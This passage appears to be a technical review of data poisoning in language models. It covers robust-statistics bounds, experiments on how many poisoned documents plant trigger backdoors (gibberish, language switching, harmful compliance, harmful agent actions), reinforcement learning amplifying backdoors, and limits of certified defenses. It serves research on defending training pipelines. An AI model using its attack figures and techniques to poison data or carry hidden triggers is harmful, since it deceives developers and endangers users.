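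Each source supplies a batch of k examples. A share η of the batches is bad and can contain anything, even data chosen after seeing all the good batches. Because the batches are the same size, η is also the share of bad examples. Each good batch consists of independent draws from a distribution within distance ω of the true one, so ω measures how much honest sources differ. Distance here is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, or twice the total variation distance.

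Qiao and Valiant prove that, with enough batches, a learner can recover the true distribution with an error of order

ω + η/√k.

No learner can guarantee an error below 2ω + η/√(2k), even with infinitely many batches. When honest sources all follow the same distribution, ω is zero and the error shrinks as the batches get larger. Without batches, the error would stay at about η no matter how much data there was.

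A small example shows where the √k comes from. Suppose 1,000 websites each contain 400 sentences that begin "The finest vegetable is the" and end in either "leek" or "turnip". On the 990 honest sites, each word is equally likely. The prankster owns the other ten sites (η = 1%) and ends every sentence with "turnip".

Of all the sentences the learner pools, 50.5% end in "turnip". No single sentence looks suspicious, so the learner can't identify which ones to remove.

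A learner that keeps the sites apart can calculate the share of turnips on each one and take the median. The shares on honest sites vary by chance around 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points (0.5/√400). As with the leeks, 1% contamination moves the median by 0.0127 standard deviations, which is about 0.03 points here. If each site had 40,000 such sentences, the standard deviation would be 0.25 points and the median would move by about 0.003 points, while the pooled learner's error would still be 0.5 points.

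As with the two possible leek lengths, the attacker has to make different truths look the same, and batches make that harder. One toss is rarely enough to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time, but 10,000 tosses make it much easier. If the distance between two distributions is a small number a, the distance between batches of k samples drawn from them is about a√k. An attacker who controls a share η of the batches can only hide a difference of about η between them, so the attacker can't make the two distributions look the same if a is much more than η/√k.

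The theorem's proof assumes that η is below 1/900, and the learner needs about (n + k)/η² batches for n possible words. With a realistic vocabulary of 100,000 words and η = 0.1%, that is at least 10¹¹ websites, ignoring constants. The learner also checks up to 2ⁿ sets of words, which is infeasible for large n.

*Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) gives a faster method with an error of order ω + η^(1−1/t)·√(t/k), where t is a whole number of at least 4. A larger t brings the error closer to the best possible but takes more time and data. The improved estimator in *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) still needs a number of batches proportional to n/η², up to logarithmic factors.

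### Learning a rule from many sources

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, extend the idea from word frequencies to rules that label inputs. They assume that fewer than half of the sources are bad and that all the honest ones follow the same distribution. The learner then works in two steps:

1. For each pair of sources, find the rule whose average error differs most between them, and call this difference their distance. Trust a source if it is close to at least half of the others.
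2. Train in the ordinary way on all the trusted sources together.

With high probability, every honest source passes, because honest sources resemble each other and are in the majority. A bad source can pass only if it is close to at least one honest source, and training on it then does little harm. The learner doesn't need to know η.

For many common kinds of rule, the resulting error exceeds the best possible by about 1/√(hk) + η/√k, where h is the number of honest sources. The first term is the usual error from learning with limited honest data, and the second is the error added by the attack. For 990 honest sites with 400 examples each and ten bad ones, the terms are about 0.0016 and 0.0005, before constants. Both approach zero as k grows, unlike the limit of η/(1 − η) for malicious noise.

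Konstantinov and colleagues also prove that the improvement depends on knowing which source each example came from. For any learner that merges the sources first, there are problems where its error exceeds η/(8(1 − η)) with probability greater than 1/20. This holds even if the attacker can't choose which sources to control. Pretraining usually merges documents this way, but a developer who records each page's address could still compare sites first.

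Doing so for a language model would be difficult. The theorem doesn't account for computing time, and step 1 requires a search through all possible models for every pair of sites. A thousand sites make 499,500 pairs. Adding sites also doesn't replace having more text from each site, because with k fixed, an attacker can keep the error above η/(8k) in some problems, however many sites there are.

### What if most of the data is bad?

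All of these methods fail when half of the sources are bad, because the learner can't tell which half to believe. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) proposes two ways to learn something even then.

In list-decodable learning, the learner returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be nearly right. In the corpus of a billion documents, the prankster wrote 1,000 of the 1,040 pages about the Little Marrow vegetable show. Only 1/26 of those pages are honest, so a vote would give the wrong answer, but a list of the main candidates could still include the true one, the leek. The prankster can't easily fill the list with false answers, since each would need enough pages supporting it to look plausible. The length of the list depends only on the honest share of pages.

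Semi-verified learning adds a few examples that someone has checked. Choosing from a list of L answers takes on the order of log L checked examples, so even a long list requires few. This suits developers, who can check thousands of documents but not billions.

The answers on the list may be rough, though. For a mean, Charikar and colleagues guarantee an error of order σ/√(1 − η), where σ is the standard deviation of the honest data. If the honest share is 1/26 and σ is 5 cm, as for the leeks, that is about 25 cm, ignoring constants and logarithms. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier methods returned only low-accuracy lists, which left the semi-verified learner with a large error too. It also notes that the best achievable rates for semi-verified learning had been an open question.

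For a language model, each answer on the list would be a complete model. Checked examples would help choose between models that differ on ordinary text. But if two models differ only when a prompt contains "seven green kettles", and no checked example contains that phrase, the examples can't separate them.

### Honest sites differ and domains are cheap

The guarantees are strongest when honest sources are alike, but honest websites differ in language, subject and opinion. In the turnip example, suppose the true shares on honest sites vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, because some sites belong to turnip growers and others to leek clubs. The prankster's ten sites now move the median by about 0.26 points, compared with 0.5 for the pooled learner. Longer sites barely help, because the variation no longer comes from having too few sentences. The theorem represents this variation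 between sites with the term ω, which doesn't shrink with k.

Konstantinov and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Qiao for honest sources that agree on the true rule but see different kinds of input. A learner can find a good rule for each source separately, but can't guarantee a single rule that works for all of them. This limit matters for pretraining because it produces a single language model for everyone.

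Developers could reduce ω by comparing only similar sites, such as gardening forums with other gardening forums. But each comparison would then include fewer sites, so an attacker would need fewer domains to make up a large share of them.

Domains are also cheap. If the prankster opens 495 sites to compete with the 990 honest ones, η rises to one third, and the median in the original example moves by 1.7 points. With 990 sites, the prankster can move it anywhere. Giving each site one vote also lets the prankster gain influence by splitting the same text among many small sites. The unit of trust should therefore be hard to create in large numbers, as an established publisher is, but most of the web has no reliable record of who owns which sites.

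A more basic problem is that an attack may need only one source. A few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, and they fit on one site. Almost all the other sites would be honest, so the learner would estimate common phrases well. But only the prankster's site contains "seven green kettles", so the share of bad sources for the words that follow this phrase is 100%. The source model can still describe such an attack if it counts only the sources that contain the phrase, but then it offers no guarantee.

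### Securing data curation

Carlini and colleagues suggest a practical version of the source model, in which a developer accepts a caption for an image only if it appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites. For text, the same rule would discard anything that only one or two honest sites report, including most of what is known about Little Marrow.

Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from a page's main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing successive crawls to find newly added text. Unlike ordinary filters, these measures use information about where text came from. The team does not test how much poison the measures would stop.

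Other researchers examine the content itself. Gupta and Passerone built a detector that checks images before training and tested it on 176,200 images and three kinds of attack (*Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, 2026). Web text is harder to check because a false claim can look just like a true one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues asked six language models to find the errors in Poison Fountain's output. The models' agreement with human judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human judges agreed with each other at 0.92 on a similar scale.

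## Does a successful attack need a share of the corpus or a number of documents?

If a few hundred documents are enough to plant a backdoor, the size of the rest of the corpus should hardly matter. A formula makes this easier to check. Let m* be the smallest poison count with which an attack works, and suppose that it depends on the size N of the training set as

m* = c·N^α,

where c is a constant. If α = 1, the attacker needs a fixed share of the corpus, and if α = 0, a fixed number of documents. To estimate α, an experimenter has to vary N.

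### Four attacks with 0.1% of the data

The first experiments on pretraining kept the corpus size N fixed. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens from Dolma. The attacker supplied 0.1% of these, or 100 million tokens, at random positions. The team then turned the models into chatbots by fine-tuning and preference training on clean data. They tested four attacks separately.

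| Behaviour | Trigger | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | yes | gibberish on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be confidential | yes | above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | yes | no consistent loss of safety |
| Preferring one product to another, or getting a factual comparison wrong | no | consistent bias towards the attacker's answer |

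Even in the third attack, the trigger changed the model's answers, often making them incoherent. Post-training had restored safety but had not removed every effect of the poison.

The team also repeated the gibberish attack with less poisoned data. Poisoning 0.01% of the corpus worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% still had a clear effect after post-training. In the 100-billion-token corpus, 0.001% is a million tokens. For a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, an attacker could therefore need 100 million poisoned tokens if the number needed grows in proportion to the corpus (α = 1), or still only a million if it stays fixed (α = 0).

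### 72 models and 250 documents

Souly and colleagues varied the size of the corpus. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. This gave eight combinations of model and corpus, with corpora ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the corpus and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

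The backdoor again made the model output gibberish after a trigger. The measure of gibberish was perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder to predict. If every token in a text had a probability of 1/50, the text's perplexity would be 50. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents and failed at every size with 100. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000. The last column of the table gives the number of documents needed to keep the poisoned share the same as in the first row.

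| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 documents | Documents needed for a share of 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

If the attack had needed a fixed share, 250 documents would have fallen far short for the largest model.

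These results put an upper limit on α. The largest corpus had an N 43 times that of the smallest. The threshold m* was between 100 and 250 documents in both, so it grew by a factor of 2.5 at most. This gives α ≤ log 2.5 / log 43, or about 0.24. The true value may well be zero, because when the corpus contained 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor appeared in all the models after training on about the same number of them.

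The figures are also compatible with the earlier study by Zhang and colleagues. Their gibberish attack clearly worked with a million tokens, and they don't report a clear effect with 100,000. The 250 documents contain 420,000 tokens, which is between those amounts, although the studies used different poisoned text and measured success differently.

The larger corpora went to the larger models. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model may learn more from each example, which could hide a real effect of dilution. Their extra runs help to rule this out, since 250 documents still worked when a model of the same size was trained on four times as much text. But over a fourfold range, the same calculation only gives α ≤ 0.66. Their smaller experiments, which keep the model the same and change the data, provide better evidence.

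### Different data for the same model

Pythia is a family of open models whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. Souly and colleagues took the 6.9-billion-parameter version from halfway through training and continued training it on data that included poisoned examples. This time the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. At each poisoned share they tested, from 0.1% to 5%, the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

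They then started from three saved copies, which had seen 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text. At the same learning rate, which sets how far each batch moves the parameters, all three reached a high success rate after four batches of pure poison. The fourfold difference in clean text had no visible effect.

Fine-tuning is much cheaper than pretraining, so it allows a wider range of N. The team used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 questions and answers, some of which taught it the same switch to German. The success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three sizes. N grew a hundredfold while m* grew by a factor of at most 1.8, so α is at most about 0.13.

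They also searched for formulas that fit the results. In the formula for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, N, so a dataset a hundred times as large requires only about five more poisoned examples. The formula for Pythia doesn't include N. The team warns that other formulas could fit the same points, so these are unreliable for datasets of a very different size.

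In a further experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Again, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. But the extra clean data consisted of harmless requests. For every harmful request with the trigger and a compliant answer, the dataset had one without the trigger and with a refusal, so the poisoned share of harmful requests was always 50%. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if only the number of refusals grew.

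### The number depends on the training procedure

m* varies between training runs, even if it doesn't grow with N. Four full batches of Pythia's training data contain 4,096 examples, many times the number used to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo a similar behaviour.

Part of the difference may come from how densely the poison is packed into batches. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues filled 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch with poison. At higher densities, the attack needed more poisoned examples to work. Training adjusts the parameters once per batch, so denser packing means fewer adjustments for the same number of poisoned examples. The team suggests that a model needs a certain number of these adjustments to learn a backdoor, but leaves this for further study. Poisoned documents scattered through a web corpus rarely share a batch, so the number of examples and the number of adjustments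 are nearly equal.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also depends on the learning rate. When the team lowered the rate by a factor of 16 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90, a larger change than any they found from adding clean data. A contamination model with a fixed budget m therefore applies to a given training procedure, and a developer can't assume that 250 is the threshold for theirs.

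### When clean data helps the attacker

Clean data was at best a weak defence in all the experiments so far. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases where clean data made the attack stronger.

In the main experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, had written 5,000 of the lists for a user named Michael. These lists contained no German, and a model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added clean lists, which the ordinary model had written for other users, the newly trained model began to answer only Michael in German. With 100,000 clean lists added, it did so 72% of the time.

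Training for as many steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, so the longer training wasn't the reason. More poison would not have worked either, since the rate was at most 4% with twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones.

They also kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share η. The success rate was 0% with no poison, rose to 58.7% at η = 30% and fell back to 0% when all the lists were poisoned.

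Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. If every training example includes the name Michael, nothing in the data connects the German tendency to the name more than to the task of writing numbers. Clean examples of the same task without the name separate the name's effect from the task's. Unrelated clean data didn't produce the effect on its own. Another experiment, with old-fashioned bird names, showed that a minimum amount of poison was still necessary. With 20,000 clean examples added, 600 poisoned ones made Gemma-3-4b-it answer in a nineteenth-century style 77.3% of the time when the prompt contained the trigger. With 100 poisoned examples and the same total, the rate was 7.7%.

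No single value of α can describe these results, because m* falls as clean data of the right kind increases. The results come from fine-tuning and mostly involve traits that the poisoned examples don't openly show. A pretraining corpus already contains much ordinary text for contrast, so the extreme case of all poison and no clean data doesn't arise there. But a developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

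### Do backdoors survive further training?

A backdoor from pretraining affects users only if it remains when the developer releases the model. Souly and colleagues tested whether backdoors last that long in two ways.

The poisoned Pythia models continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier batches. Three mixtures were too few to conclude which makes the backdoor last longest. The clean text also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, a phrase that resembled the trigger sometimes caused a switch to German, but after more clean training this rarely happened. Clean data had a stronger effect in fine-tuning, where 100,000 clean examples after all of the poison brought the attack's success rate on Llama close to zero. The claim that a constant number of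 poisoned samples is enough therefore needs the condition that the poison is spread throughout training.

The second test imitated safety training. The team treated German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones and taught the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples were enough to bring GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate below 30%, and Pythia's rate fell almost to zero. However, this training directly opposes the planted behaviour, which a real developer may not know, and the team says it has not assessed realistic post-training.

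Zhang and colleagues used a standard form of post-training, though with a larger amount of poison. Afterwards, their models still produced gibberish but didn't comply with harmful requests. This may be because safety training pairs many harmful requests with refusals but includes nothing about answering in gibberish. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may instead have been too weak to learn a complex behaviour such as writing a coherent answer to a harmful request.

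### A backdoor in an agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more complex behaviour and put the models through longer post-training. The attack aimed to make an agent carry out a harmful action whenever a trigger appeared. An agent is a language model that can take actions on a computer as well as write text.

The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and each trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 short documents. Post-training used only clean data and had three stages: fine-tuning on examples, training on preferences and reinforcement learning on computer tasks.

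The trigger was either a rare string, which an attacker would have to get into the agent's input, or an ordinary string, which could appear in a user's own request without the attacker's help. For each of about 1,000 test prompts, the team drew 32 answers and counted the prompt as a success if at least one contained the harmful action. They argue that a released agent will encounter the trigger many times and that the attacker needs only one success. They also report the share of single answers that contained the action. The table gives both rates after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

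| Parameters | Ordinary string, 32 answers | Ordinary string, single answer | Rare string, 32 answers | Rare string, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

With the 4-billion-parameter model and the rare string, 1.8% of answers contained the action, and 10.5% of prompts had at least one such answer among 32. If every answer had had the same 1.8% chance of containing the action, about 44% of prompts would have had at least one. The successes must therefore have been concentrated on a small number of prompts.

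Clean post-training did little to remove the backdoor. With the ordinary string, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate in 32 answers was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Models trained without poison never took the action.

Success also rose with the size of the model. All three sizes had the same amount of poison in a corpus of the same size, so neither the share nor the count can explain the rise. This supports the suspicion that larger models learn more from the same poison, which may have offset some of the dilution in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. But the results varied a lot between training runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle model and the ordinary string.

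### Lower amounts of poison

The main runs can't separate share from count, because they all used a corpus of 100 billion tokens. Hu and colleagues also did a few runs with less poison, in which the smaller models had smaller corpora. In the five runs with 250 poisoned documents, which covered all three model sizes, the agents never took the harmful action. The table shows the runs with a rare string and more than 250 poisoned documents. Each success rate is based on 32 answers from a single training run, after all post-training.

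| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

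Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the corpus predicts success well. The same count of 50,000 documents gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, and a share of 0.025% did far better than one of 0.07%. The largest model did slightly worse with 50,000 documents than with 2,500, which the team attributes to noise. With the ordinary string, two runs with 2,500 documents ended at 0.0%.

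The failure with 250 documents does not refute the earlier result. These documents were about 200 tokens long, compared with 1,680 in the gibberish experiments, so 250 of them had about 50,000 tokens, an eighth as many. The set of 2,500 documents is the closest match in tokens, and the backdoor barely worked with it. The planted behaviour was also more complicated and had to survive more training. The required number of documents could still be constant at some higher level, but finding out would take several runs for each setting.

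### Reinforcement learning can bring a backdoor back

In the agent experiments, reinforcement learning left the backdoor about as strong as before or weakened it a little. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) reports that it can also make a backdoor much stronger. The attacker poisoned the fine-tuning data of Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to teach them to consult an outside tool that the attacker controlled. After fine-tuning, the attack's success rates were only 0% to 0.2%. After ordinary reinforcement learning, which the attacker hadn't touched, they were 40% to 98% on inputs like those in training and 13% to 30% on new ones.

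The tool always gave correct answers, so a model that happened to consult it earned a higher reward than it could alone, and training made consulting the tool more common.

*Kerkoporta* (2026) reports a different outcome for coding agents backdoored during fine-tuning. A short phase of clean reinforcement learning repaired the damage that poisoning had done to the agents' ordinary work, but hardly changed the attack success rate. The difference probably arises because most harmful behaviours earn no reward in ordinary tasks, so training does not strengthen them. Training also rarely penalises them, because without the trigger they seldom appear.

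Both studies planted the backdoor in fine-tuning, so they don't show whether reward can revive a backdoor from pretraining in the same way. But Zhang's result suggests that measuring m* before the developer has finished training the model can overestimate it. In most experiments, a backdoor with a 0.2% success rate after fine-tuning would count as a failed attack, and the poison count would seem too small, but the same count may be enough by the end of training.

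### False claims without a trigger

A false claim about a real subject has to compete with accurate pages, unlike a backdoor with a rare trigger. The main evidence here comes from Zhang and colleagues, who chose 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons and planted a preferred answer for each, always the wrong one for the facts. They then used questions that were not in the poisoned text to test which of two opposing answers the model assigned a higher probability. After post-training, the poisoned models favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did. One generated the claim that Texas has a slightly smaller area than California.

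The attack's budget of 100 million tokens comes to at least a million per comparison, more than twice the number of tokens in the 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor. The team didn't try smaller amounts for this attack. Graf and colleagues planted company preferences with the same share of poisoned data, but these mostly disappeared after clean fine-tuning.

Neither experiment varied the number of accurate pages about a subject, which may be the quantity that matters. Suppose that a false claim succeeds when the poisoned pages outnumber the accurate pages about the same subject by some fixed ratio. For a popular subject, such as the size of Texas, the number of accurate pages grows in proportion to the corpus, so m* does too, and α is 1. For an obscure subject, such as the Little Marrow vegetable show, the corpus may already contain every page that exists. A larger crawl would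 then add no accurate pages, and the prankster's 1,000 pages would still be enough.

### How far the count result reaches

There is strong evidence that one group of attacks needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, whatever the size of the corpus. In these attacks, a rare trigger causes a simple and abrupt change, such as gibberish or a switch of language. The evidence covers pretraining with up to 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens. For compliance with harmful requests, it covers only fine-tuning, with the number of refusals tied to the number of poisoned examples.

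Current corpora are much larger. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* was trained on 33 trillion tokens, 127 times as many as in the largest poisoning run by Souly and colleagues. If α stayed at or below 0.24, the threshold would rise from at most 250 documents to at most about 800. If the attacker needed a fixed share of the corpus, the threshold could be as high as 32,000. The figure of 800 is an extrapolation, and it assumes that longer training changes nothing else. The poisoning runs used at most about 40 tokens per parameter, while developers now often use hundreds or more.

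For attacks that make agents take harmful actions, there are too few runs to tell whether success depends on a share of the corpus or a number of documents. The only amount that has worked across several runs is 0.1% of the corpus. For attacks that implant false claims without a trigger, the amount of poisoned text needed may depend on how much clean text the corpus contains about the subject, which neither the share η nor the count m measures.

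## Why can a model have low average error and still contain a backdoor?

A few hundred documents can plant a backdoor without contradicting any theorem that assumes at most a share η of the training data is contaminated. Many of those theorems bound the average error, which a backdoor with a rare trigger hardly changes.

### One input in a billion

Let D be the clean distribution of inputs, T the set of inputs that contain the trigger, and p the probability that an input drawn from D is in T. Take two models that give the same answers outside T, f without a backdoor and g with one. Only the inputs in T contribute to the difference between their average errors, so

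error(g) − error(f) = p × (error of g on T − error of f on T) ≤ p.

The last step holds because an error rate can't rise by more than 1, so whatever the attacker does with the triggered inputs, the average error rises by at most p.

Suppose one message in a billion contains "seven green kettles" by chance, and the phrase always triggers the backdoor. If the clean model is wrong on about 5% of messages, the backdoored one is wrong on at most about 5.0000001%. A developer who tests it on a million ordinary messages has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including even one that contains the phrase.

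Developers of language models usually measure the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. This loss has no upper limit, but the argument still works. If the loss on triggered inputs rises by L, the average rises by pL. Even an enormous increase of L = 50 raises the average by only 0.00000005.

If the average error is at most ε, the error on T is at most ε/p, so a guarantee on average error can rule out the backdoor only if ε is smaller than p. For 1,000 poisoned documents in a billion, the nasty-noise bound of 2η is 0.000002. Dividing by p gives 2,000, which doesn't help because an error rate can never exceed 1.

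The guarantee gives information about T only if 2η is smaller than p. Since η = m/N, m must be less than pN/2. If training documents contain the phrase as often as users' messages do, pN is the expected number of honest documents with the trigger. The guarantee then protects a phrase only if the honest documents containing it outnumber the poisoned documents by more than two to one. For a phrase in 1% of a billion documents, 1,000 poisoned documents can cause an error of at most 0.02% on inputs with that phrase. For the kettles, pN is 1, so a single poisoned document makes the guarantee uninformative.

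*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) describes a spam filter that lets through any message with a hidden mark and otherwise works normally. Manoj and Blum prove that, for some kinds of classifier with spare capacity, the number of examples an attacker needs to plant such a backdoor doesn't depend on the amount of clean data. With enough clean data, the poisoned share can therefore be arbitrarily small, while the error on clean data stays low.

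A backdoor with a common trigger is harder to hide. If the trigger appears in one request in a hundred, the average error can rise by up to a percentage point, and a test with 10,000 requests will include about 100 with the trigger. This limits attackers who want ordinary users to set off the backdoor without the attacker's involvement, like the one triggered by an ordinary string in the agent experiments by Hu and colleagues.

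### Could the test include triggers?

A developer could expose the backdoor through the choice of test distribution, but only if they knew the trigger phrase. If 1% of the test messages contained "seven green kettles", a perfect backdoor would add as much as one percentage point to the error, which is easy to notice.

Testing many phrases doesn't solve this. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10¹² three-word phrases. If the developer adds a random one to each test message, the chance of picking the right one is one in a trillion, even smaller than the earlier p. Trying each phrase once, at 1,000 messages a second, would take about 32 years. Near misses would probably do little to narrow the search, because Souly and colleagues found that phrases similar to the trigger rarely worked after further clean training. The trigger also might not be three words long, or even a phrase.

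The developer needs a limit on the error for the worst possible trigger. An average over triggers doesn't provide one, because each trigger has a tiny weight in it.

### A certified bound on average loss

Many theorems in robust statistics leave out constants, so they don't give a usable number for a particular dataset. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated such numbers for binary classifiers in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*.

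The attacker sees the clean data and the defence, and adds r poisoned examples for every clean one. When r is small it is nearly equal to η, but r = 30% corresponds to η = 23%. The defender discards every example outside a "feasible set", for instance those too far from the centre of their class, and then chooses the model with the lowest total loss on the remaining examples.

For any model θ, let C(θ) be its average loss on the clean data and W(θ) the highest loss that any feasible example could have. Each poisoned example that gets through adds at most W(θ), so the total training loss, divided by the number of clean examples, is at most

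C(θ) + r·W(θ).

The defender chooses the model with the lowest total loss, so for any model θ, that total is at most θ's average clean loss plus r times the highest loss θ has on any feasible example. Losses are never negative, so the chosen model's clean loss can't exceed this bound either. Suppose some θ has an average clean loss of 0.05 and a loss of at most 1.5 on every feasible example. With r = 3%, the chosen model's clean loss after any attack is at most 0.05 + 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.095.

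To find the θ that gives the lowest bound, Steinhardt and colleagues repeatedly find the feasible example with the highest loss under the current model, then adjust the model to reduce its loss on both that example and the clean data. The examples they collect also form an attack, and the bound can't be tightened below the damage that attack does. For a convex loss, which has no local minima to get stuck in, the gap between the bound and the damage closes as the dataset grows.

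The results depended heavily on the data. The team first assumed that the defender knew the true centre of each class. With r = 30%, they certified that the error would be at most 7% for handwritten ones and sevens and 10% for pictures of dogs and fish, and no attack they tried raised the actual error above 4%. For film reviews, an attack with r = 3% raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contained 89,527 different words, many of them irrelevant to the verdict, which gave the attacker more room within the feasible set. The defence was also much weaker when the defender had to calculate the centres from poisoned data. With r = 30%, an attack that moved the centres raised the error for the digits to 40%.

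*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar spread without any defence. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error by less than 4 percentage points for some pairs of digits and by over 30 points for a set of spam emails. An increase of 30 points is far above 2η, but it does not contradict the 2η guarantee, which is for a learner that minimises the number of mistakes. These classifiers minimise a loss that also depends on how badly wrong each answer is, so a few extreme examples can have a large effect.

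The certified bound assumes that the dataset is large enough for the training loss to be close to the loss on new inputs, and that discarding outliers doesn't change the clean data much. It also assumes that the loss is convex, which it isn't for a language model. Steinhardt and colleagues note that if the loss isn't convex, an attacker could steer training into a bad local minimum, and the bound would no longer hold. Calculating the bound also requires the clean data, which a developer under attack doesn't have, so the researchers recommend using the calculation to judge defences at the design stage.

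Even without all these limits, the result would still be a bound on average loss. In the image experiments, the models fitted the poisoned examples almost perfectly once there were more than a few. This did little harm because the models could easily fit the feasible examples without performing much worse on other data. In a backdoor attack, however, a model that fits the poisoned examples well has learned the behavior the attacker wanted.

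### Honest text that looks like an outlier

Discarding outliers, whether with a feasible set or the spectral filter, would probably remove more than a small fraction of clean web text, because so much of it is unusual in some way.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains what a learner loses by ignoring unusual examples. He treats the data as a mixture of many small groups, such as photos of one bird species from one angle. A few groups are common and many are rare, so a sample of n examples includes many groups only once. Some of these groups make up about 1/n of the data, and learning from their one example noticeably improves accuracy on new inputs. Others are so rare that learning from them barely helps. The learner can't tell from a single example which kind of group it came from, so to benefit from the more frequent groups it has to memorise examples from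 the rarest ones too.

Feldman calls a label memorised if the model gets it right after training on the example but would probably get it wrong otherwise. He proves that when an example is the only one from its group in the training data, failing to fit it adds to the expected error, by an amount that depends on how the group frequencies are distributed. One calculation assumes 50,000 training examples and 50,000 groups, with the i-th most common group having a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their group. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible error, which is itself about 15% if there are ten equally common labels.

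The theory also covers wrong labels. If a group has many examples, the learner can infer the right label from the others and ignore a wrong one. If the group has only one example, the learner does best to memorise its label, as long as most labels are right. So a model that learns who won the Little Marrow vegetable show from a single accurate page will also learn the wrong winner from a single false page.

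*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested the theory on image classifiers. The classifiers had memorised outliers and wrong labels, but also examples that significantly improved their accuracy on similar test images. The theory is about labels, so it applies to text generation only by analogy.

Text filtering provides more direct evidence. In *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) flagged the 10% of documents whose typical word frequencies were furthest from the median. When they added Chinese text to an English corpus, at 1% of its size, the filter flagged nearly all of the Chinese text. Above 20%, it flagged Chinese text no more often than chance. Seo and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since a model can't learn a language from too little text. But how much text 1% represents depends on the size of the corpus. In a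 corpus of a billion documents, it is ten million documents, or about 15 billion tokens. Souly and colleagues trained some of their models on less than that in total.

They also tested the common method of discarding documents with unusually high or low perplexity. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score over five kinds of task from 5.78 to 8.22, but lowered the score for symbolic problems from 13.22 to 7.91. They suggest the filter removed small but useful amounts of mathematics and code.

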